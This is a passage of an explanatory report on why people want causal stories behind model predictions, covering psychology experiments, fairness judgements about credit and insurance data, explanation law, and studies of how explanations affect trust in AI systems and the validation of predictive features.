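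Tracing a circuit can still help people investigate the world. It may show them what the feature is, so they can measure it in new patients or change it in an experiment. It may also reveal a feature whose origin they already know, such as the side markers on the COVID-19 X-rays, and they can tell from this that the network is likely to fail at a new hospital.

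## Why do people want a causal story, and when do they accept a predictor without one?

A causal explanation helps people decide what to do and anticipate where a prediction will fail. But people look for one even when they only need a good prediction. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, mostly with everyday events and invented categories rather than classifiers.

### The search for a mechanism

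Ahn and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Covariation versus Mechanism Information in Causal Attribution*, let people ask questions about events such as a driver named John having an accident on Route 7. According to Johnson and Ahn's *Causal Mechanisms* (2017), most questions were about possible mechanisms, such as whether John was drunk or the car had a mechanical fault. People seldom asked whether anyone else had crashed. The study was testing traditional theories in psychology, which proposed that people find causes by comparing cases. If many other drivers crashed there too, the cause was probably the road or the weather, and if nobody else did, it was probably something about John.

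A mechanism may seem more convincing only because it implies a correlation. For example, anyone who hears that John can't drive will assume that he is more likely to crash than other people. Ahn and colleagues tried to separate the two. One group of participants rated how strong a correlation was implied by a statement such as "John does not know how to drive". A second group received either that statement or a purely statistical one of equal strength, for example that John is much more likely than other people to have an accident. The second group blamed the accident on the proposed cause much more readily when given a mechanism.

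The statistical sentence leaves open what it is about John that leads to accidents, so people can reasonably find it less satisfying as an explanation without undervaluing statistics. It would be just as useful for predicting whether John will crash again.

Other experiments show more directly that a mechanism affects how people interpret data. Johnson and Ahn describe research by Fugelsang and Thompson in which people learned how often two events occurred together. The same kind of evidence changed people's minds more when they could imagine a mechanism (cut brake lines causing a car accident) than when they couldn't (a flat tyre preventing a car from starting). Expectations about a mechanism can even reverse the usual effect of timing. People normally find a causal link more believable when the effect follows quickly, but when they thought a hidden ball was rolling slowly down a shallow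 ramp, they found the link more believable after a longer delay.

It can be rational to be less convinced by the same data when no mechanism comes to mind. Suppose a trial's result is ten times as likely if a treatment works as if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought the treatment had a 50% chance of working should now put the chance at 91%, while someone who started at 2% should go up to only 17%. A plausible mechanism raises the starting figure, so the same trial justifies more confidence. Johnson and Ahn give the example of a real trial in which covering warts with duct tape removed 85% of them, compared with 60% for the usual freezing treatment. They expect many people to doubt this result until they hear the researchers' explanation that the tape irritates the skin, which provokes an immune response to the virus that causes warts.

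The reasoning only works if the lack of a known mechanism is informative. A mechanic who can't think of any way for a flat tyre to stop an engine from starting has good evidence that it doesn't. Before 2017, an eye doctor who couldn't think of any way to tell a man's retina from a woman's had much weaker evidence that it couldn't be done, because nobody knew enough about the subtle ways retinas vary.

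### How explanations hold categories together

People also use causal knowledge to decide which things belong together. Any two objects share countless features, such as weighing less than a ship, so shared features alone can't explain why "bird" is a useful category and "things that weigh less than a ship" isn't. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that the difference depends largely on people's theories about the world. A bird's wings, feathers and hollow bones seem to belong together because we can explain how each helps it fly.

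Later experiments tested this idea with invented categories. Johnson and Ahn give the example of a small animal that lives in water, eats fish and has many offspring. They contrast it with something that lives in water, eats wheat and is flat at one end, and that people use to stab bugs. Only the first set of features makes sense as a kind of thing. People learn categories like the first more easily. They are also more willing to assume that a property of some members applies to new ones, and they need to see the property in fewer members before they assume this.

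People can draw different conclusions from the same data depending on the causal story they have been told. In an experiment by Hagmayer and colleagues, which Johnson and Ahn describe, participants learned which molecules killed cells. Large white molecules always did, small grey ones never did, and small white and large grey ones each did half the time. Participants who had been told beforehand that a genetic mutation made molecules white judged small white molecules much more likely to kill a cell than large grey ones. Those told that a mutation made molecules large made the opposite error. When participants were told instead that air pressure caused the colour or size, their estimates stayed close to 50%. They presumably thought that a mutation could change what a molecule does, whereas air pressure would only change how it looks.

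Sloman (1994), in *When explanations compete*, studied how explanations affect people's willingness to generalize from one group to another. Participants estimated how likely a statement was, both by itself and given a related fact. *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) describes two of the examples. In the first, people found it more believable that many furniture movers have a hard time financing a house once they were told that many secretaries do. A modest income would explain both. The second example was about bad backs, which secretaries might get from sitting all day and furniture movers from lifting. When the explanations differed like this, the related fact made people *less* willing to believe the conclusion.

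That drop is hard to justify. If many secretaries have bad backs, that suggests, if anything, that bad backs are common, not that furniture movers have healthy ones. Sloman proposes that people tend to focus on one explanation at a time, so once they have thought of sitting as the cause of bad backs, lifting seems less plausible.

Explanations can also override general resemblance. In a study by Bob Rehder that Lombrozo and Gwynne describe, people were introduced to an invented species, the kehoe ant. If they learned that one ant's thick blood made it immobile in cold weather, they expected the same of other ants with thick blood, almost regardless of how many other features the ants shared.

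Lombrozo and Gwynne then asked whether an explanation has any effect beyond the causal facts it contains. They told 252 people about items such as the narp, an invented plant whose speckled pattern comes from a certain gene and attracts butterflies that help with pollination. They asked each person why narps have the pattern. Some cited the gene, some the butterflies and some both. Participants then judged whether two other speckled plants would share further details of the narp's pattern, such as its density. One plant had the same gene but used the pattern as camouflage, while the other had a different gene but also attracted butterflies.

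Everyone had the same facts, but people who had explained the pattern by its function were more likely to extend its details to the plant with the same function. The corresponding link was weaker for people who had mentioned the gene. So even when two people know the same things about a feature, the explanation each prefers can affect what they predict.

### Learning to predict by constructing a story

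Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing causal stories*, tested what people do when they only have to predict, which none of these studies shows. They gave people a prediction task, then surprised them with questions about what they had seen. The study compared two accounts of how people learn. In the first, people learn a direct link from a feature to an outcome, much as a simple classifier does. In the second, they construct a story about how the outcome comes about and keep only the details that matter for their goal.

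In the first experiment, 482 participants saw a black or white cube or cylinder on a machine and predicted whether the machine would light up. For some participants only shape mattered, and for others only colour. Most learned the rule within five trials. After 16 trials, the researchers asked participants to pick the picture they had just seen from four options.

Only about 45% chose correctly. Another 30% chose an object that shared the relevant feature but not the irrelevant one. For example, someone who had learned that cubes light up the machine and had just seen a black cube might choose the white cube. People chose this option more often than the object with the right colour but the wrong shape, but the difference was statistically significant only in the group that received no feedback on the last trial. Another group saw only two trials, too few to learn the rule, and remembered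 the last picture better.

In the second experiment, 359 people watched a cube slide down a ramp and stop at one of four positions. They had to predict whether it would cross a finish line between the second and third positions. The colours of the cube and the ramp showed how much friction each had. Both affected where the cube stopped, but only one affected whether it crossed the line.

When the researchers unexpectedly asked for a cube's exact position, people mostly knew the correct side of the line but often got the position wrong. If a cube had stopped just short of the line, people who were off by one position usually placed it further back instead of just over the line. For another group, the researchers moved the line forward, between the third and fourth positions. People in this group who misjudged a cube at the second position tended to choose the third instead of the first. The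 cubes stopped in the same places for both groups, and only the question people were trying to answer changed.

These errors show that people can lose information about everything else when they learn a predictor, but not that they had constructed a causal story. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that a person who had only learned to watch the cube's colour and ignore the ramp would make the same mistakes. People might also have confused the last picture in the first experiment with an earlier one that fitted the rule.

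In the third experiment, which was a better test, 239 people saw only still pictures of the cube before and after it moved. In one group, the cube ended up at the bottom of the slope, as we would expect. In the other, the ramp faced the opposite way, so the cube seemed to have gone up the slope and over the top. Both groups learned equally well to predict which cubes would cross the line, so the lack of an obvious explanation did not make the pattern harder to learn. By the end, both were right about 80% of the time.

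The groups differed when the researchers turned the ramp round. People who had seen cubes go downhill mostly expected them to keep going downhill, now in the other direction. Among people who had seen cubes go uphill, some expected the cube to keep moving towards the finish line, as if somebody were pushing it, while others expected it to go uphill again, as if the ramp were launching it.

| Story that fits all of a person's answers | People who saw cubes go downhill | People who saw cubes go uphill |
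|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide down ramps | 95 | 7 |
| Something pushes cubes towards the finish line | 6 | 27 |
| Ramps launch cubes uphill | 0 | 45 |
| None of these | 19 | 40 |

Shin and colleagues built a statistical model of each account. The two fit almost equally well overall, with correlations of 0.97 for the causal model and 0.96 for the feature-only model, but the causal model had seven adjustable numbers and the feature-only model had 16. The feature-only model made an important error in predicting that people's answers would be mirror images when the ramp was turned round, which was true for the downhill group but not for the uphill group.

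This is fairly good evidence that many people had a story in mind, but not that everyone did. A third of the uphill group gave answers that fitted none of the three stories, and the researchers had devised those stories themselves. When participants explained their answers in writing, 23% of the responses mentioned something like friction, force or momentum, and another 23% indicated that the participant was guessing.

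Of these examples, the uphill group most resembles people who use an unexplained predictive feature. They could predict the cube's motion well without knowing the reason for it. Their guesses about the reason differed, but this didn't affect their predictions until conditions changed. Then people with the same training and record of success made opposite predictions.

### Satisfying stories that are wrong

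Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, showed that people can keep believing a story after the evidence for it is discredited. Participants read two case studies of firefighters. Some read cases suggesting that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others read cases suggesting that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the relationship. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the cases, but participants' beliefs about firefighters continued to reflect what they had read.

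It is easy to explain why taking risks would make someone a better firefighter, or a worse one. A risk-taker may act quickly when a building is about to collapse, while a cautious firefighter may avoid getting trapped in it. People who have thought of such a reason still have it after they learn that the cases were fictional, and it can seem to support the belief on its own. Anderson and colleagues suspected that forming explanations was part of why the beliefs survived. If they were right, asking doctors or managers to explain a classifier's puzzling feature could make them slow to give it up when later data show that it predicted the category only by chance.

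A good story can also lead people to break the rules of probability. Ahn and Bailenson, whose study Johnson and Ahn describe, asked people to explain why someone called Kim had a traffic accident. People thought it more likely that Kim was nearsighted *and* there was a severe storm than that either explanation alone was true. This is an error, because two events together can't be more probable than either one. But the two explanations fit together well, since it is easy to picture a nearsighted driver failing to see the road in heavy rain. The error disappeared when the researchers replaced the explanations with bare statistics, for example that Kim has more accidents than other people and that there were more accidents than usual that night.

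The direction of a causal story can affect judgement. Tversky and Kahneman found that people think a blue-eyed mother is more likely to have a blue-eyed daughter than a blue-eyed daughter is to have a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common among mothers and daughters, the two probabilities must be equal. Perhaps people find it easier to imagine a mother passing on her eye colour than to reason backwards from the daughter.

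People make these errors about simple events that they understand fairly well. When a predictive feature is unexplained, they have less knowledge to check a story against. The officer in the first section, for example, decided that employees who install their own web browser are informed consumers. Feeling that a feature makes sense is therefore weak evidence of having found the reason for it.

### Why policymakers resisted credit scores

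When a prediction is about a person, people also want a causal story because they want to know whether that person deserves the result.

Car insurers in the United States charge many drivers with poor credit more because credit scores predict insurance claims. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat studied the resulting political debate in *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019). Insurers argued that the scores were fair to use because they predicted claims, but policymakers wanted to know why the scores predicted them. Policymakers objected when the likely reason suggested that insurers were charging people for something that wasn't really their fault. They also objected when the scores treated good and bad behaviour alike. For example, one driver may have a low score after ignoring bills and another after losing a job, but an insurer that looks only at the score will charge them the same.

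Many policymakers wanted exceptions rather than a ban. A summary by The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes proposed rules for "extraordinary life circumstances", which would protect people whose credit had suffered after an event such as the death of a spouse or child. The summary concludes that policymakers objected to the predictions when the results conflicted with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the predictions were mysterious or confusing.

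The objections still depended on beliefs about causes, however. People need some idea of why drivers with poor credit make more claims to judge whether charging them more is punishment for bad luck. Even so, more detail about the mechanism would not necessarily have reduced the objections. If researchers had proved that money worries distract drivers and so cause accidents, people would have understood the link more easily, but they might have objected more to basing premiums on it.

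The insurance industry seems to have realised this. When statistics did not persuade policymakers, its representatives repeatedly said that credit scores were a sign of personal responsibility, and that people who are careful with money also drive carefully. The story is plausible, and it makes the higher premium seem deserved. It is also testable. If carelessness explains the link, drivers whose credit collapsed because of a spouse's illness should make no more claims than similar drivers with good credit. If they make as many claims as other people with low scores, something else must be responsible. Without such a test, the story is mainly evidence of which explanation policymakers were willing to accept.

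### Which predictors Americans consider fair

Kiviat then asked whether ordinary Americans react the same way. *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?* (Kiviat, 2021) reports a February 2019 survey of 1,095 adults, weighted to represent the country. Each person considered a car insurer predicting claims and a lender predicting missed loan payments. For each company, they rated 16 types of information on a five-point scale from "very unfair" to "very fair". Respondents read that the companies had done statistical analysis and said every type helped with the prediction.

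People rated the 16 types very differently, so a successful prediction was not enough to make them all seem equally fair. About three-quarters thought it fair for an insurer to use a driver's accident history and for a lender to use rent payments. About as many thought it *unfair* for an insurer to use grocery purchases. Web browsing, social media and grocery shopping ranked at the bottom, alongside race and sex. This suggests that choice isn't people's main concern, since they choose their groceries but not their race.

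The same information could seem fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

| Information | Fair for a car insurer to use | Fair for a lender to use |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding tickets | 75% | 33% |
| Credit report or score | 36% | 68% |

So people were not simply objecting to companies having the information. They were not objecting to a particular way of collecting it either. Half thought it fair for an insurer to use a device in the car that records sharp turns and hard braking, but only about 30% thought it fair to use one that records where or when someone drives.

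Kiviat also asked people to explain some of their ratings. The most common reason they gave for considering a type of information fair was that it was related to what the company wanted to predict. A few relied on the statistics alone. One wrote that if moving house often went with accidents, it seemed a fair thing to consider. These respondents accepted a predictor without a causal story, but far more people supplied one.

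Their stories took two forms. Some respondents saw the two situations as similar, reasoning that a person who doesn't pay the cable bill probably won't repay a loan either. Others took the information as a sign of character, saying that someone who is responsible with credit will be a responsible driver, or that someone who rarely moves is stable and will repay a loan. Kiviat notes that people used character more often when the two situations had little in common. An argument from character is much easier to apply to unrelated situations, since almost any habit could be a sign that a person is reckless or reliable.

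Respondents who considered information unfair sometimes denied that it was related to the prediction. More often, they complained that it grouped together people who deserved different treatment. One wrote of driving at night, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." People move house because they are evicted, but also for a better job, for college or to look after relatives. Some respondents accepted that a prediction might work on average but still called it unfair to the individual.

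This objection has a limit, because every prediction from a group average treats different people alike. A driver may brake hard out of recklessness or to avoid a child, yet respondents rarely complained about data on braking. Kiviat concludes that people object to grouping people only when the groups seem badly drawn. When a culture has two stories about the same fact, people disagree about whether using it is fair. For example, 36% thought it fair for a lender to count a person's recent addresses and 37% thought it unfair.

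The survey probably overstates how far people will accept such data in one way, because respondents were told that the information worked and that companies wanted it for a legitimate purpose. However, some respondents didn't believe the information was predictive, so their low ratings don't show what they think of a predictor that works. The written reasons also came after the ratings, so people may have reacted first and justified their reaction later, as they may have done with the firefighters.

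With those reservations, the two studies suggest when people will accept a predictor without knowing much about its causes. They accept it readily if it closely resembles what it predicts, as past accidents resemble future ones, because a rough story then comes to mind easily. They are much more reluctant if it seems unrelated and somebody has to pay more because of it. A rule based on breakfast fruit would have both problems. Predicting a patient's sex from a retinal photograph doesn't blame or penalise anyone, so we can't infer from these findings how patients or doctors would react to it.

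### What companies must explain by law

Policymakers asked insurers why credit scores predict claims, but the main laws on explaining such decisions don't require an answer. Selbst and Barocas reviewed American credit law and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018 and found that both deal almost entirely with inscrutable models, not nonintuitive ones. These laws help people find out what rules a model uses, but not why it uses them.

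In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application has to send the applicant an adverse action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles the applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The lender has to name the factors that actually counted against the applicant, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. It can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But under the official commentary on the rules, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

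The old credit-scoring system from the first section shows how little a stated reason may tell an applicant. Somebody who had lived at the same address for two years received 27 points, and somebody who had just moved in received 39. If the lender refused the first person and accurately gave "length of residence" as a reason, that person would naturally assume that staying longer would help. In fact, moving would have raised the score immediately, while staying would not have brought it back to 39 for another five and a half years.

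The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because the agency's automated assessment had rated her credit too poor.

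The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because people need a concise explanation they can understand. The court suggested that telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

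The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, with the same strengths and limits as those researchers produce for classifiers. Suppose the agency told a customer that she would have passed with two fewer addresses in the past five years. She could check whether the agency had counted her addresses correctly and complain if it had not. She would not learn why people who move often miss more payments, or whether the reason applied to her. Many of them might have been evicted, while she had moved for work.

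People usually fill this gap with intuition. According to Selbst and Barocas, lawyers and computer scientists who call for explanations often assume that once people can see a rule, they will recognise whether it is reasonable. Intuition works for rules that are obviously sensible or wrong, but not for real patterns that are merely strange, and machine learning is valuable partly because it finds such patterns. For these cases, Selbst and Barocas also want developers to document how they built the model and why they made their choices.

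## What evidence helps people understand such a prediction and trust it to the right degree?

An explanation can leave people feeling that they understand a model even if they couldn't predict its next output. While writing about the classifier that used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They took this as a sign that the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

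Researchers can ask people whether they understand a model, or test whether people can predict its output. They can also ask people how much they trust it, or record when people follow its answers. Trust is calibrated if people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers yes or no and is right in 80 of 100 cases. One doctor follows it in 80 cases picked at random, accepting 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. This doctor also overrules four wrong answers by luck, and so is right 68 times, compared with 80 if the doctor had always followed the model. Another doctor also follows the model in 80 cases, but accepts 76 right answers and only four wrong ones, and so is right 92 times. The two doctors might well give the same reply if asked how much they trusted the model.

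### Predicting what a model will do

People can predict some models very well without knowing how they work. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Without being told what the ranking was based on, participants practised on pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

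The researchers expected people to succeed only if the algorithm's concept was available (it comes to mind easily in that setting), compact (people can think of it as a single idea) and aligned (people apply it much as the algorithm does).

| What the algorithm ranks posts by | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Number of likes | None |
| Severe toxicity, as judged by a neural network | None |
| Share of punctuation marks that are commas | Available |
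| Good writing for some posts and bad writing for others, depending on their likes | Compact |
| Number of likes plus random noise | Aligned |

People correctly predicted what algorithms would do 85% of the time when the algorithms met all three conditions and 54% of the time when they didn't, compared with 50% for guessing. Even for the hardest algorithm to predict in the first group, people were right 79.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the easiest in the second. Complexity mattered much less. People predicted the neural network for toxicity well, but did little better than guessing with an algorithm that only counted words such as "I" and "my".

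Part of this result is true almost by definition, since nobody can predict random noise. The result for commas is more informative about unexplained predictive features. Anyone can see the commas and could apply the rule after hearing it, but hardly anyone thinks of it, so a good description may be enough to make such a model predictable. Similarly, ophthalmologists could use the signs of sex in a retina only after someone had described them.

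However, people can predict well without finding the right rule. Posts with many likes usually have many retweets too, so a person who thinks the algorithm counts retweets will predict well even if it actually counts likes. About 8% of participants scored at least 80% even though their description of the rule matched the real one weakly or not at all. Popowski and colleagues measured prediction, not trust, and their participants learned nothing about whether any of the rankings was good.

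People are also poor judges of how well they can predict a model. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, had 200 people predict the answers of a program that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Some saw only the program's answers, some also saw a heat map over the words, and others saw the same information as a bar chart. In some versions, the researchers added random noise to the program's scores for individual words. Participants also rated how predictable the program seemed and how much they trusted it.

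Noise made people's predictions worse but didn't make the program seem less predictable. Heat maps made the program seem more predictable than bar charts did, but didn't improve people's predictions. Yet people trusted the program less with heat maps than with bar charts or no explanation.

People's ratings of how predictable the program was had a correlation of 0.56 with their trust in it, but only 0.05 with their correct predictions. When Schuff and colleagues took the other ratings and conditions into account, people who found the program more predictable were somewhat better at predicting it, while those who trusted it more were worse.

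They suspect that participants fell back on their own opinion of each sentence, which made the program feel familiar even when it was erratic. In an earlier experiment with an invented shape-classification task, people had no such opinions, and their ratings did distinguish between more and less predictable systems. People may also have no opinions about an unexplained feature, in which case they might at least notice that they can't predict the model.

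### Explanations that raise trust in any model

Language models can now write an explanation for almost any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether these explanations help. They showed 128 people seven displays of the kind researchers use to explain models, including SHAP charts, LIME charts and heat maps. Everyone saw each display once by itself and once with an explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol.

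Average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale when people had the text, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. People whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust, and the rise in their sense of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust.

Both measures record how people felt. Truss and colleagues didn't test whether people had understood the displays or would follow the model at the right times, and they accept that a logical-sounding text could create only an illusion of understanding. The texts also gave people reasons for trust unrelated to understanding. One text, about a heat map for finding faults in circuit boards, stated that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Perceived understanding rose more for this display than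 for any other, and trust also rose strongly. People can reasonably trust a tool more after reading such a figure, but it doesn't help them understand how the model works.

Correct information can even raise trust in a model that deserves none. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that used only race and gender to predict whether candidates would pass the American bar exam, which people must pass to practise law. It predicted that Black men would fail and that everyone else would pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time, so the model's accuracy of 93.7% is less impressive than it sounds.

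The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group also saw figures for the model's accuracy. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and test scores and short profiles of similar candidates. All the information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule.

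| | First two groups | Group that saw everything |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 75.3% | 89.3% |

The extra charts increased people's reliance on wrong answers about as much as their reliance on answers in general, so they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also raised the average trust score from 16.8 in the first group to 25.3 in the third. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

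The study was small, and Correll and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme model. But their participants had a great advantage over someone facing an unexplained feature, because they knew what race and gender were and that a law exam shouldn't depend on them. Someone with no expectations about a feature may have little to judge by except the amount of information and how professional it looks.

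### Relying on the right answers

Experienced people who get to watch a system succeed and fail can do much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a quiz tournament with 23 expert players and 16 AI systems. In one part, a team first agreed on an answer without help, then saw the answers of two AI systems, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. The researchers compared the team's first and final answers across 1,440 decisions to see when teams accepted good advice and when they accepted bad advice.

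The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. They would have reached only 78% if they had ignored their own knowledge and always picked a right AI answer when there was one. Teams switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where this could have happened, and in 3.9% they failed to switch to a right answer after starting with a wrong one. But agreement could mislead them. When one of the two systems repeated the team's mistake, the teams missed the other system's right answer 64.5% of the time.

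Gor and colleagues also tested how well each of 57 properties of the explanations, by itself, predicted whether the AI's answer was right and whether the team chose that answer. The best predictors of a right answer were whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and whether its reasoning was coherent (72%), both as rated by a language model. The players' choices depended more on superficial properties, such as whether the explanation contained quotations (70%). Only one property, whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question, ranked near the top for predicting both.

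The researchers didn't vary the explanations at random, so we can't be sure that any of these properties caused the choices. Good explanations may simply be more common for easy questions. But the players clearly learned during the tournament, because when the two systems disagreed, the teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. People can learn when to trust a system from its record alone, without knowing why it is right, as long as they find out quickly whether it was. Quiz players find out within a minute, but a doctor may wait years to learn whether a predicted disease appears.

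In a study of diabetic retinopathy, an explanation did help doctors, mostly by making them faster. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a network that divides a retinal photograph into small overlapping squares, scores each for signs of disease and averages the scores. The highest-scoring squares are therefore part of the calculation, unlike a heat map that another method produces afterwards.

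Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions: alone, then with the model's answer and confidence, then also with boxes around up to 12 high-scoring squares. A third of the photographs showed no disease, a third showed mild disease and a third showed moderate disease.

| | Alone | With the model's answer | With the answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
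| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The researchers picked photographs so that the model was right for exactly 75% of them. A doctor who copied every answer would have scored 75%, about the same as the doctors who saw the answers without boxes. The boxes added less than three percentage points overall, which could easily be due to chance. They may have helped more with mild disease, where scores rose from 62% to 73%, but that rise was not statistically significant.

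The model's wrong answers had no detectable effect on the doctors' accuracy, which is a good sign that their trust was calibrated. But each set of 60 answers included only 15 wrong ones, so the study could have missed some harm. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the study. The doctors became much more accurate with the boxes, but their confidence in their own judgements hardly changed (3.8 out of 5 alone and 3.6 with the boxes), so it was a poor guide to how much the model had helped them.

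The boxes were useful because doctors could look inside them and check for a known sign of the disease, such as a small bleed. On a separate set of photographs in which ophthalmologists had marked the damage, 96% of the boxes contained such a sign. Ophthalmologists could not check the heat maps for sex in this way.

### Evidence about the feature itself

When people can't judge a feature by looking at it, they need evidence from tests. Medicine has standards for such tests because researchers often discover biomarkers (measurable signs of a disease or its likely course) by searching large sets of molecular data. *The metastatic spectrum in functional and non-functional NENs*, a review of tumours that arise from hormone-producing cells, describes four gates that a biomarker should pass. Discovery produces a short, "biologically coherent" list of measurements. Analytical validation standardises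 how laboratories handle samples and checks that the measurements are precise. Clinical validation tests the biomarker in independent patients at several institutions, using cut-offs chosen beforehand. Clinical utility requires that using the biomarker improves patients' health, avoids unnecessary procedures or saves money.

Of the four gates, only the demand for biological coherence is a problem for an unexplained feature. A feature can pass the other three before anyone knows its mechanism.

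The features from the lung cancer example show what different tests can rule out. Suppose researchers run the tests below in order and drop each feature as soon as it fails one.

| Test | Feature that fails | What the test rules out for the others |
|---|---|---|
| New cases from the same collection | A feature that matched by luck | Chance |
| Cases from a national register | The telephone code | The way the first hospitals recruited people |
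| Comparing people with the same smoking habits | The box of matches | Smoking as a confounder |
| An experiment that changes the feature | The substance that tumours release | The disease as the cause of the feature |

Only smoking passes every test, but the blood substance may still be the best way to detect cancer. The fourth test matters to a government that wants to prevent cancer, but not to a hospital that wants to detect it.

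Testing at other sites also helps identify chance findings from a small first study. *The Future of Tumor Markers* describes a study that measured 1,463 blood proteins and followed people for about 12 years. The researchers could not reproduce earlier links between proteins and cancer risk, particularly those from bowel cancer studies of 100 people or fewer.

Djoumessi and colleagues tested their retinopathy model on ten outside collections from Asia, Europe and South America. It was right for 91% of test photographs from its original source and for between 77% and 97% in the other collections, so it doesn't depend on one clinic's camera. The researchers attribute the two lowest scores to poor image quality and uneven brightness. They didn't retrain the model for the new collections, which matters because adjusting it to each site would prevent the test from showing how it performs on unfamiliar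 data. As with the matches, success at many sites can't rule out a confounder present at all of them.

**Subgroups.** A model can be accurate on average but work poorly for one group of people. The bar exam model had an accuracy of 93.7%, but a small table of its predictions by race and gender would have been more informative than all the charts participants saw, because it would have shown that the model predicted every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Comparing subgroups can also reveal that a feature merely identifies a group. If a pattern in an X-ray predicts a disease in men and women together, but not among men or among women separately, it is probably a sign of sex. However, researchers can only compare groups recorded in the data, and if they compare many small groups, a few will differ by chance.

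**Removing or altering the feature.** If researchers change a feature in the input and the output changes, the model does not ignore that feature. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the side markers on X-rays. Researchers can also train a second model without the feature. If it performs worse on new cases, the feature contained information that the other inputs lacked. *Integrating multi-omics with machine learning*, a review of biomarkers that combine several kinds of molecular data, similarly requires a new biomarker to add something to established clinical measurements and existing models. A feature that adds nothing may still be a real sign of the disease, because another input may contain the same information.

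**Known confounders.** The same review asks researchers to adjust for differences in patients' backgrounds, their health and the equipment. Adjustment rules out a confounder only as well as researchers have measured it, and small errors can matter a great deal. In the lung cancer example, carrying matches added no information once we knew who smoked. Suppose one in ten people, ill or healthy, gives the wrong answer about smoking. Among the 468 people recorded as nonsmokers, 45 carry matches, and 40 of them have cancer (89%). Of the other 423, only 26 have cancer (6%). Matches seem to be a powerful predictor even among nonsmokers, but only because they identify smokers who said they didn't smoke. A researcher could easily conclude that smoking doesn't explain the link between matches and cancer.

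**Prospective trials.** In a prospective study, researchers record the model's predictions before anyone knows the outcomes, so the predictions can't rely on information from later in a patient's treatment. A trial of the model's effect on patients' health can also test whether an accurate model leads to worse decisions, as the pneumonia model would have. *Dynamic Immune Responsiveness in Breast Cancer* makes the point that a model's success on old records doesn't show that cancer patients do better when it guides their care.

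Few models have reached this stage. According to *Toward trustworthy artificial intelligence in multi-omics*, most AI systems that combine several kinds of molecular data have been tested only on past cases. The study with six ophthalmologists also used past cases. Two-thirds of its photographs showed disease, compared with 27% of the collection they came from, so we can't assume the model would help as much in everyday screening.

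An untested mechanism, however plausible, doesn't rule out other explanations, but it does make predictions that can be tested. Yamashita and colleagues proposed that men's retinas are redder because a layer of blood vessels is thinner in men. If this is the whole reason, men and women whose layers are equally thick should have equally red retinas on average. If measurements confirmed this, doctors would also have reason to expect the model to make mistakes in patients whose layer had become thinner through disease, which they couldn't have guessed from the model's accuracy.

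### Documenting how a model was built

None of these tests can show whether a company should use a feature to make decisions about people. Selbst and Barocas propose documentation that would let outsiders judge the developers' choices even when they can't judge the model's rules by intuition.

The documents would cover what the developers wanted to achieve, what limited them, how this shaped the model and what people do with its output. For example, a lender might train a model to predict missed payments or profit, and might or might not pay for extra data about people with little credit history. One lender might automatically refuse everyone whose predicted chance of default is above 50%, while another might have a loan officer review everyone between 40% and 60%. Both could use the same model, so no explanation of the model would reveal this difference.

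Selbst and Barocas describe two ways of opening these documents to scrutiny. Developers could publish an impact statement before they use the model, like the ones American law requires for projects that affect the environment. It would include the options they rejected and their reasons, and the public could comment on a draft. Alternatively, the documents could stay private until a regulator or a court asks for them. The GDPR already does roughly this by requiring a private assessment of any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk.

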